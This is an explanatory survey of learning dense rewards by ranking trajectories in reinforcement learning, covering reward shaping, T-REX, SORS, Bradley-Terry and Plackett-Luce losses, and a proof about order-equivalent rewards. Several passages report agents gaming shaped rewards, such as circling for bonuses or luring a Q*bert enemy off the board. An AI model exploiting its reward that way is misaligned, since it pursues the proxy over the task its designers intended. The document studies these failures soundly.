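# Learning dense rewards by ranking trajectories in reinforcement learning with sparse or delayed rewards

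## Sparse rewards, reward shaping and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, and it defines the task. In many tasks the reward is almost always zero, or it arrives all at once long after the actions that earned it, so the agent struggles to work out which actions helped. One remedy is to train a second reward function, usually a neural network, that gives a reward at every step and ranks whole episodes in the same order as the original reward. This idea grew out of earlier work on reward shaping and learning from comparisons.

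### The basic quantities

Suppose an agent in a small grid world must fetch a key, carry it to a locked door and open the door. The agent earns a reward of 1 for opening the door and 0 for every other step. DoorKey, a standard test environment, works much like this. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) used it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* to test ways of adding rewards safely.

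The state is the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. An action is what the agent does next, such as stepping forward or picking something up. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and a stretch of a trajectory is a segment. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rules by which actions change the state, the reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

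The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

R(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, an agent that opens the door on its 20th step earns a return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83. One that opens it on the 40th step earns about 0.68, and one that never opens it earns 0.

The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Their difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average. If the agent faces the key and the best policy would open the door ten steps from now, the value of this state is 0.99⁹, or 0.914. If the agent turns away and has to turn back, it loses two steps and the expected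 return drops to 0.895, so the advantage of turning away is about −0.018. Early in training, the agent has to estimate differences this small from episodes that nearly all end without a reward.

### Why rare rewards make learning slow

The key-and-door reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. With a delayed reward, by contrast, each step generates some reward, but the agent receives the sum only later. Both make credit assignment slow, for somewhat different reasons.

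With a sparse reward, the agent must reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything about how to reach it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that an agent whose first estimates lie below the true values may need time exponential in the size of the state and action space just to find a goal. Even then, the agent learns little from one success. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, and after the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it moves the entry for (s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the whole table starts at zero, the first success changes only the entry for opening the door. The second success changes the entry for the step before that, and so on back towards the key. Replaying stored experience speeds this up, but it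 does not shorten the wait for the first success.

An agent with a delayed reward receives feedback more often than one with a sparse reward, but it cannot tell which steps produced the reward. A total of 15 after twenty steps could come from twenty mediocre steps, or from a very good start followed by a mistake. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs many such windows with different mixtures of good and bad steps. The delay also breaks the Markov assumption, because the reward depends on earlier steps that the current state may not record.

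Much of the evidence on learned dense rewards comes from a benchmark with delayed rewards. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) uses delayed versions of six locomotion tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid. The simulated bodies range from Swimmer, with 8 observed quantities and 2 controls, to Humanoid, with 376 and 17. Each body has to move forward, and the agent controlling it normally gets a reward at every step. In the delayed versions, the environment adds up the step rewards and gives the agent the total every 20 steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. Because the original step rewards still exist, an experimenter can train one agent on the delayed reward, one on the step rewards and one on a learned reward, and measure how much of the gap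 between the first two the third closes. The test is fairly easy, though, because an episode of 1,000 steps still contains 50 rewards, while the key-and-door agent gets one at best. Memarian and colleagues call these sparse-reward environments, but results on them are weaker evidence about truly sparse tasks than the name suggests.

Sparse and delayed rewards remain difficult to learn from, even with larger networks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) counts them among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

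### Reward shaping

The obvious fix is to reward the agent for intermediate steps. This is a form of reward shaping, which means changing or adding to a reward to speed up learning. For example, the agent could get a small reward for approaching the key and a little more for picking it up. However, it may learn to collect these extra rewards instead of completing the task.

In a classic example of reward shaping going wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance and then to drive to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus whenever it headed towards the goal, while heading the other way cost it nothing. They report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, though retellings such as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*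 (2025) usually place the circles around the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes the passage in his lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and reduces the problem to a short chain of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this for ever eventually yields more than any finite reward at the goal.

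Other agents have learned the same kind of loop. DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, in which the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the best policy was then to go in circles instead of finishing the race. Forbes and colleagues recall a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper behind Klassen's slides, found the form of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds to each step from s to s′ the discounted change in it:

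F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that climbs to a state of higher potential gets a bonus, and it pays the bonus back when it climbs down. The proof can go through a telescoping sum. Add up the discounted extras along a trajectory of n steps from s₀ to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so it cancels. Only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain. The agent cannot change where it started, so −Φ(s₀) shifts the return of every available trajectory by the same amount. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows. The shaped problem therefore has optimal action values Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q(s, a) is the original optimal value. Since Φ(s) is the same for every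 action in a state, the best action does not change. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

In tasks that end after finitely many steps, the last term matters because the agent influences where it finishes. Suppose that in the key-and-door task, with γ = 1, the potential is 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. An agent that picks up the key and idles until time runs out would keep a bonus of 0.5 without opening the door. Forbes and colleagues credit the fix to Grzes, who in 2017 set the potential to zero at the final step of every episode. The idle agent then loses the 0.5 at the end, so its total is 0. An agent that opens the door gets 0.5 for the key and 1 − 0.5 at the door, for a total of 1, the same as under the original reward.

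Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or a positive linear transformation can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. A dense reward learned from rankings does not usually have the potential-based form, so showing that it is safe requires a different argument or extra assumptions. Such a reward also often changes during training, whereas the classical guarantee, as Bahrpeyma stresses, covers a fixed potential. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that vary with time.

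How much potential-based shaping helps depends on the potential. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, a Q-learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values have Φ(s) added. If both choose actions by differences between Q-values, as nearly all Q-learners do, they also behave identically. A bad potential is therefore equivalent to a bad choice of initial Q-values. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which would make the shaped problem almost trivial, but the agent is trying to find that function. Ng, Harada and Russell cut learning time substantially by using rough estimates instead, such as the distance to the goal in a grid world, although someone still had to know that this distance was the right thing to measure.

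### Learning a reward from comparisons

The other line of work began with tasks for which nobody could write a reward down at all. People who cannot put a number on a backflip can often tell which of two attempts was better, and a model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 turns such judgements into scores. It gives each item a hidden score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the difference between their scores. For two trajectories A and B, with the return under the learned reward as the score, the formula is:

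P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two trajectory segments have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A segment whose return is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose return is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. Training adjusts the reward function so that the model assigns high probability to people's actual choices. Since the return is the sum of the rewards at each step, fitting it to comparisons of whole segments also gives a reward for each step.

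In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used deep networks to learn rewards from human comparisons. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A reward network learned from their choices while the agent trained on the network's current output. Each judgement took three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

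Alongside the human judges, Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic oracle, a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its labels, agents on the robotics tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. They suggested that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. This explanation came after the fact, and the experiment did not isolate the effect, but later work set out to produce it deliberately.

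The method worked less well on Atari games. Agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, and with human labels the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. When the reward network learned only from comparisons made at the beginning of training and was not updated afterwards, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to try to win them, and played endless volleys.

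*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, rather than from a steady supply of judgements. Earlier methods of learning a reward from demonstrations looked for a reward that made the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so they tended to reproduce the demonstrator's faults. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations were better than others, so an agent trained to maximize it may outperform the best demonstration.

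For the robotics tasks, the demonstrations came from a half-trained agent, and T-REX used only the worst of them, as few as nine. It drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets, and each snippet took the rank of its trajectory. The labels were noisy because a poor trajectory may contain a good stretch, but this method turned a few demonstrations into thousands of training examples. T-REX trained five reward networks on different random pairs, using the logistic loss that follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, and then trained a new agent on their average output plus a standard penalty on effort. The new agent beat the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but not always on Ant.

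For Atari, Brown and colleagues used twelve demonstrations per game and hid the score from the reward network. The results, in game points, were these:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

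The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled the demonstration's score in four. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero. The most striking result, on Q*bert, is also the least reassuring, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly there. The agent got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

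T-REX tolerated some error in the rankings. On Hopper, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. With rankings from paid online workers, who agreed with the true order in only 63% to 88% of pairs, the agent still outperformed the demonstrator on five of the eight games. T-REX could also learn from demonstrations ranked by when an improving agent had produced them, with later ones assumed to be better.

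### Letting the environment do the ranking

In the main T-REX experiments, the ranking came from the games' true scores, just as Christiano and colleagues' oracle used the true reward. In both cases, the known reward stood in for a human judge for convenience, and the aim was to show what an agent could learn when no reward function was available.

SORS, an algorithm by Memarian and colleagues, learns a dense reward from the sparse or delayed reward that a task already provides. The original reward gives little guidance about single steps, but it can score every trajectory the agent produces. SORS ranks the agent's own trajectories by return, fits a dense reward to the ranking and trains the policy on that dense reward, repeating the process as new trajectories come in. It needs no demonstrations or human labels, but it does need trajectories with different returns. If a task rewards only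 opening a door and the agent has never opened it, every trajectory scores zero and there is nothing to rank. The agent receives the same observations and rewards as an ordinary reinforcement learner, so any gain in speed has to come from how it uses them.

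## How a reward is trained to rank trajectories

SORS alternates between fitting a reward network to rankings and training a policy on the network's output. Its results depend on choices such as how to label ties and how long the compared trajectory segments should be.

### The training loop

In SORS, Memarian and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. The agent acts at random for 2,000 steps, and the program stores its trajectories along with the original rewards.
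2. The program draws pairs of stored trajectories and labels the one with the higher original return as the better of the two.
3. The reward network takes each state and action of a trajectory and outputs a number. The discounted sum of these numbers is the trajectory's learned return.
4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two learned returns into a probability that the better trajectory wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.
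5. Gradient descent changes the network's weights to lower the loss.
6. The updated network assigns new rewards to the stored steps.
7. The policy trains on these rewards, the agent collects new trajectories with it, and the program returns to step 2.

SORS uses the original reward only for the labels in step 2 and never trains the policy on it directly. Every 1,000 environment steps, it makes 100 updates to the reward network, each on ten pairs, so a run of a million steps uses about a million comparisons. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the initial 2,000 random steps contain only two episodes, which make a single pair.

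Step 6 matters because SORS trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, which reuses old experience many times. Without this step, stored experience would keep rewards from outdated versions of the reward network. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which trains agents from human comparisons, also relabels all stored experience whenever the reward network changes. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience but need far more of it. Even after relabelling, the agent's Q-function still reflects the old rewards and takes time to adjust to the new ones.

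### One pair in numbers

Take two trajectories of three steps each. The reward network currently gives the better one the rewards 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worse one 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. Without discounting, the learned returns are 0.6 and 0.2. The probability that the model assigns to the correct order is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.6 − 0.2))) ≈ 0.60

and the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. If the network had the two returns the wrong way round, the probability would be 0.40 and the loss 0.91.

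Let R₊ be the learned return of the better trajectory and R₋ that of the worse. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − P) with respect to R₊ and +(1 − P) with respect to R₋. Each return is an unweighted sum of its steps' rewards, so the derivative with respect to each reward is the same as for the return, about −0.40 for every step of the better trajectory and +0.40 for every step of the worse one. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes the better trajectory's three rewards up and the worse trajectory's three down with equal strength.

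If each reward could move independently by a tenth of its derivative, the better trajectory would have the rewards 0.14, 0.34 and 0.24, and the worse one 0.06, −0.24 and 0.26. The returns would be 0.72 and 0.08, the probability of the correct order about 0.65 and the loss 0.42. In the worse trajectory, the reward for the last step falls as much as the reward for the middle one, even though the network had given the last step a high reward and it may have been a good move. A single comparison doesn't show which step made the trajectory worse.

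The rewards come to differ between steps because one network produces them all. If both trajectories begin with the same action in the same state, the comparison pushes the reward for that step up by 0.40 and down by 0.40, so the changes cancel. Over many pairs, the reward rises for steps that occur mostly in better trajectories and falls for steps that occur mostly in worse ones. These changes also generalize to similar states that the network has not yet been trained on.

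In SORS, discounting multiplies the gradient on each step's predicted reward by γ for every step that came before it. With γ = 0.99, the 100th step of a trajectory gets 37% of the weight of the first step, and the 1,000th gets less than 0.01%. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out, which amounts to assuming that the judge does not care when something happens in a clip.

### Ties and pass/fail rewards

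The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a draw. With a sparse reward, however, most pairs may be draws.

The SORS loss settles a tie by the order in which the program drew the two trajectories. It checks whether the first has an original return less than or equal to that of the second. In a tie this is true, so the second counts as better. The next time, the same two trajectories may come up in the opposite order, and the label flips. If their learned returns differ by d, the average loss over both orders is

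−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

where σ is the logistic function. This is lowest when d is zero, so on average ties pull the two learned returns together. The individual updates are noisy, because even when the learned returns are already equal, each draw pushes every step in them by 0.5 in an arbitrary direction. Christiano and colleagues get the same average effect without the noise by giving half the label to each side, and Lee and colleagues allow this label too.

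Other methods leave out ties. IMAP, a method for teams of agents introduced in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2026), ranks finished episodes by their outcomes and discards pairs with equal outcomes. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from images, also excludes equal pairs because they express no strict preference. A model can also give ties their own probability, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) does for human judgements.

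For a pass/fail reward, this choice determines what the network learns from most of the data. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task opens the door in 5% of its episodes. About 90% of random pairs are then two failures, and fewer than 10% are a success and a failure. Discounting gives fast successes a higher return than slow ones, but every failure still has a return of 0.

An agent can fail by carrying the key to the door and running out of time, or by spending the whole episode in a corner. A learned reward that matches the original ranking exactly must give both episodes the same return, so the return can't reflect that the first came closer to success, which is just what a struggling agent needs to learn.

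The learned reward can still help through its timing. Like potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero, it could reward the agent for picking up the key and take that reward back at the end if the door is still shut. Both failures would then have a total reward of 0, but the agent would get some feedback along the way.

Even this is possible only if the comparisons are between complete episodes, but Memarian and colleagues define agreement over trajectories of every length. Under that definition, one unrewarded step and two consecutive unrewarded steps both have an original return of 0, so they must have the same learned return, and the second step's learned reward must be 0. The same argument applies to every unrewarded step that can follow another. A learned reward that agreed perfectly with a pass/fail reward in this sense would be just as sparse as the original.

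The learned reward can also be helpfully dense because the network fits the ranking imperfectly. A near miss shares most of its states with successful episodes, so a network that has learned to reward those states will tend to rank the near miss above a hopeless failure. The SORS loss counteracts this tendency because it pulls the returns of any two failures together. If the program discards ties, no comparison counteracts it. Discarding ties therefore looks like the better choice for pass/fail tasks, although it gives up the aim of fully matching the original ranking. This conclusion is inferred from the form of the two losses, not from experiments.

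Christiano and colleagues thought ties were informative as long as they were not too common. Their synthetic judge often compared two Atari clips with no reward in either, but ties never made up a large majority of their data. In a hard pass/fail task, ties do make up a large majority of comparisons, at least early in training.

Ranking successful attempts above failed ones also does not guarantee a useful reward. *Event2Reward* (2026) trained a model for robot tasks partly on pairs of successful and failed attempts. The model picked the successful attempt in 414 of 433 such pairs that it had not trained on, with the two attempts in swapped order. Yet the average score over training on four tasks was only 19.4% when the shaping reward came from a second output of the model, which estimates progress at each step. Training the model on relations of progress instead of success and failure raised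 the score to 36.7%. The test is indirect, because the shaping reward did not come from the output that ranked the attempts. The connection is closer in SORS, where the step rewards add up to the return that the loss compares.

### Segments or whole episodes

A program can compare whole episodes or short segments. A whole episode has a known outcome, so its label is correct, but that label covers every step. A segment's label covers fewer steps, which helps narrow down the ones that mattered, and one episode contains many segments.

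Christiano and colleagues saved human time by using short clips. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human time. When the labels come from the environment, comparisons take almost no effort to collect, so short clips lose this advantage. They also create a new problem, because the environment may not have given a reward during the clip.

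Abboud and Gal (2026) encountered this problem in *ARMS*, which extends SORS to groups of agents that find their way through a grid without colliding. In the original task, an agent receives a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint it reaches. The delayed version adds up these rewards and gives the agent the total every 20 or 30 steps, but the reward network learns from segments of only 16 steps. If segments start at random times, about 20% of them contain no delayed reward when the delay is 20 steps, and about 47% when it is 30.

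Even a segment with a payout can have a misleading label, because the agent may get credit for earlier steps despite doing nothing useful in the segment. With a 20-step delay, a payout on the segment's first step rewards 20 steps, 19 of which happened before the segment began. On average, a payout inside a segment covers only 8.5 of that segment's steps. Abboud and Gal acknowledge that some segments are uninformative but report that the reward network still learned useful signals. They sampled 8,192 pairs in each round of reward training, so much of the error could average out.

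T-REX avoids empty segments by giving each snippet the rank of its trajectory, but the resulting labels are noisy. IMAP compares only completed episodes, so a single label can cover up to 1,000 steps. When rewards are delayed, segments that begin just after one reward and end with another would be short and correctly labeled, provided the program has access to the reward times. A pass/fail task has only one reward, so shorter segments help little, because nearly all of them end before the agent has opened the door and tie at 0.

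### Controlling the scale

Once the order is right, the network can lower the logistic loss further just by making its rewards larger, even though a ranking doesn't specify how large they should be. In the worked pair, doubling every reward increases the gap between the returns from 0.4 to 0.8 and reduces the loss from 0.51 to 0.37. Multiplying the original rewards by ten reduces the loss to 0.02.

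The scale of the learned reward affects the policy trained on it. According to *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022), very large rewards make optimisation less smooth, while very small ones leave little difference between the values of good and bad actions, so errors in the Q-function matter more. Soft actor-critic also weighs reward against a bonus for varied behaviour, and changing the reward's scale shifts that balance.

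SORS limits the scale of the reward through the structure of its network. The last hidden layer has four outputs, each between −1 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program keeps the weight vector at length 1, so the reward for each step stays between −2 and 2. SORS also averages four networks that start from different random weights, which reduces the variation between runs. Christiano and colleagues also average an ensemble, but they normalise each network's output first because the networks learn different scales.

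IMAP adds a penalty on the squared rewards to its loss, so larger rewards lower the loss only if they improve the rankings enough to outweigh the penalty. It computes each step's reward from learned value functions instead of predicting it directly, but the penalty would work the same way for an ordinary reward network. ARMS passes its outputs through a tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and then divides them by ten. Abboud and Gal found that this division greatly improved performance, even though it leaves the order of the rewards unchanged.

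Comparisons can also leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. If the network adds 0.1 to every step, the returns of two 16-step segments both rise by 1.6, so their difference and the loss stay the same. The policy can still be very sensitive to this change. In a task where the episode may end early, adding a positive constant encourages the agent to keep going, while adding a negative one encourages it to finish quickly. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the rewards to an average of zero, though this is a convention and doesn't show that zero is the right average. Comparisons between complete episodes of different lengths do constrain the constant, which is a reason to include some of them.

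A related safeguard limits the influence of wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues assume that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 5% and 95%. One contradictory label can then add at most about 3 to the loss, however far apart the learned returns are. They introduced this to handle human error, but it also limits the effect of labels that wrongly credit a segment for earlier steps.

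### Ranking more than two at a time

Original returns can put any number of trajectories in order, and splitting that order into pairs may waste information. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best trajectory from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For K trajectories in order from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

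P = ∏ₖ exp R(τₖ) / (exp R(τₖ) + exp R(τₖ₊₁) + … + exp R(τ_K))

Suppose we add a third trajectory, with a learned return of 0, to the pair in the example, and the trajectories, from truly best to worst, have learned returns of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The probability of picking the best trajectory first is 0.45, and the probability of then picking the second-best from the remaining two is 0.55. Multiplying these gives the whole ranking a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.17 for a random order. With only two trajectories, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

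In theory, the full list is statistically more efficient than separate pairs, but experiments have not shown a consistent benefit. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They trained reward networks on such rankings, some with the Plackett–Luce loss on the full list and others with the Bradley–Terry loss on all the pairs it implied. They tested lists of three, four and five images on three tasks, with five runs each. The pairwise loss had the higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference favoured the full-list loss, with 26% success against 7% for lists of five on a button-pressing task, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

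*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the two losses on ranked lists of ten trajectory segments, which is closer to the setting of SORS. Training with pairs was more stable and gave better results on all but two of the tasks. *HALO* (2025), which learns a reward for robot navigation from ranked actions, states that the Plackett–Luce loss is more stable and makes training more efficient because it avoids a very large number of pairs at each step. That is a good reason to use lists when there are many candidates, but the direct comparisons are better evidence of which loss trains the better reward. The Plackett–Luce model also assumes a strict order. In a pass/fail task, a list of ten episodes might contain one success and nine tied failures, and the program would have to drop the failures or order them arbitrarily.

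Memarian and colleagues suggested a different kind of loss as future work, one that compares the ranks themselves. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, built a method around this idea, called R4. Its labels are ratings, such as 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good, which people normally supply. At each training step, the program takes one trajectory from each rating class, computes the learned returns, ranks them from 0 upwards and measures how far each rank is from the rating. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the learned returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the mean squared error:

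((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Ordinary ranks don't provide a useful gradient for gradient descent, because a small change in a return usually leaves its rank the same, and the rank jumps by a whole number when two returns cross. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually. For the returns 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and Kharyal and colleagues give 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 as an example of soft ranks. More smoothing makes training easier but the ranks less accurate.

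The method's solutions are guaranteed to be complete and minimal, meaning that the reward functions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that rank every trajectory in a higher rating class above every trajectory in a lower one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors and follow from some fixed reward, that the network can represent that reward, and that the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones. A second version of the proof allows each soft rank to be off by a limited amount, about 0.45 for three classes. The soft ranks in the example above are off by 0.5 to 0.7, which is too much, but Kharyal and colleagues report that the ranks are exact for a wide range of smoothing strengths.

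The guarantee covers only the trajectories in the dataset and does not determine which of the many fitting rewards training will find. It also places no condition on trajectories within the same class. R4 never compares two trajectories from the same class, so it treats ties much as IMAP does. With a pass/fail reward, there would be only two classes, and each training step would compare one success with one failure.

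The experiments mainly compared R4 with RbRL, an earlier rating-based method that sorts learned returns into bins with fixed boundaries. With a fixed dataset and simulated ratings, R4 led to faster learning or higher final returns on all three robotics tasks. When agents received new ratings during training, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and three methods that use pairwise preferences, including PEBBLE. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods on three of six tasks and reached significantly higher final returns on four tasks. R4 also had its own schedule for collecting ratings and its own way of choosing trajectories. Without these additions, it did about as well on two of the three tasks tested, so the loss probably accounts for much of the gain.

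Eight people then each rated 100 trajectory segments in one or both of two tasks. They used 4 to 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns. R4 still beat RbRL on both tasks. None of these experiments tested R4 on sparse rewards. The simulated ratings came from binning environment returns, which is close to what SORS does, but those returns summed rewards given at every step. An experimenter could rate trajectories by a sparse return instead, though a pass/fail reward would again yield only two classes.

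### Reward and policy as players in a game

All of these losses treat the set of trajectories as given. In the full training loop, the policy produces the trajectories that train the reward, and the reward trains the policy. Sikchi and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. The reward player learns a reward function that satisfies a set of rankings, and the policy player learns behaviour that earns a high return under it. They developed the idea for imitation learning, where the basic ranking places an expert's behaviour above the agent's. T-REX is the special case that uses the Bradley–Terry loss and takes all its rankings from a fixed set of trajectories.

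A regression loss can set the scale of the learned reward directly. For each ranked pair, the network is trained to output 0 at every step of the worse behaviour and a chosen number k at every step of the better one, and the loss is the squared distance from these targets. The learned reward at a state is then k times the share of visits that come from the better behaviour, so a state that both visit equally often gets k/2. Rewards stay between 0 and k, and inflating them does not reduce the loss. However, every step of the better behaviour has the same target, whether or not it contributed to the result.

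Sikchi and colleagues tried two arrangements for how fast each player in the game should update. When the policy leads, the program trains the reward almost to convergence on rankings of the agent's current behaviour, then updates the policy in a few small steps. When the reward leads, the program keeps rankings from all earlier policies and makes only small changes to the reward. With a single demonstration, both arrangements came close to the expert's performance on five simulated locomotion tasks.

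The policy-led and reward-led arrangements performed differently when the task changed during training. When new demonstrations showed a one-legged robot hopping backwards instead of forwards, the agent adapted faster with the policy leading, because a leading reward still had to satisfy outdated rankings. When the robot became 20% heavier but the goal stayed the same, the agent did better with the reward leading. SORS is closer to the reward-led arrangement because it draws pairs from a store of past trajectories and makes a limited number of reward updates at a time. This suits a task with a fixed goal. A large store also keeps early failures available for comparison after the agent has begun to succeed regularly.

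Sikchi and colleagues proved that when neither player can improve much, the agent's performance is close to the expert's, with a gap that shrinks as the players' errors shrink. The proof relies on ranking the expert above the agent, so the result does not apply to SORS, which has no expert, only the agent's best trajectories so far.

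## The case for replacing the original reward

SORS trains the policy on the learned reward alone. This looks riskier than potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policies in every environment. Memarian and colleagues justify the choice by proving that, in a deterministic environment, two rewards that put all trajectories in the same order have the same best policies. If the learned reward orders trajectories as the original does, the original is unnecessary, and the policy can train on whichever equivalent reward is easiest to learn from.

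### Equal order, equal best policies

Memarian and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ total-order equivalent if, for every pair of trajectories τ₁ and τ₂,

R(τ₁) ≤ R(τ₂) exactly when R′(τ₁) ≤ R′(τ₂)

where R and R′ are the discounted returns under r and r′. Ties count too, so two trajectories with equal returns under one reward must have equal returns under the other. The theorem applies to deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. In such an environment, total-order equivalent rewards have exactly the same set of optimal policies.

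The proof has four steps:

1. In a deterministic environment, the agent's choices settle the whole trajectory. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is therefore the return of the best trajectory that begins in state s with action a.
2. Action a is optimal in s if Q*(s, a) is at least as large as Q*(s, b) for every other action b. By step 1, this means that the best trajectory beginning with a ranks at least as high as the best trajectory beginning with any other action.
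3. That condition depends only on the order of the trajectories and not on the size of their returns. Since r′ gives the same order, a is also optimal under r′.
4. The same reasoning runs from r′ back to r, so neither reward has an optimal action that the other lacks.

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task stands at a fork. If it goes left, it can open the door on the 20th step, for a return of 0.83, or never open it, for a return of 0. If it goes right, it can open the door on the 40th step at the earliest, for a return of 0.68. A learned reward might give these three trajectories returns of 2, −5 and 1.9, or of 100, 0 and 1. Both sets of returns keep the original order, so left is still the best choice. The sizes of the returns matter when outcomes are partly random, because the agent then has to compare averages.

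The theorem covers fewer environments than the guarantee for potential-based shaping, but where it applies it allows far more rewards, including ones that enlarge some differences in return and shrink others. Memarian and colleagues also place no restriction on the form of the reward, whereas some earlier work on rewards that share optimal policies considered only weighted sums of a fixed list of features.

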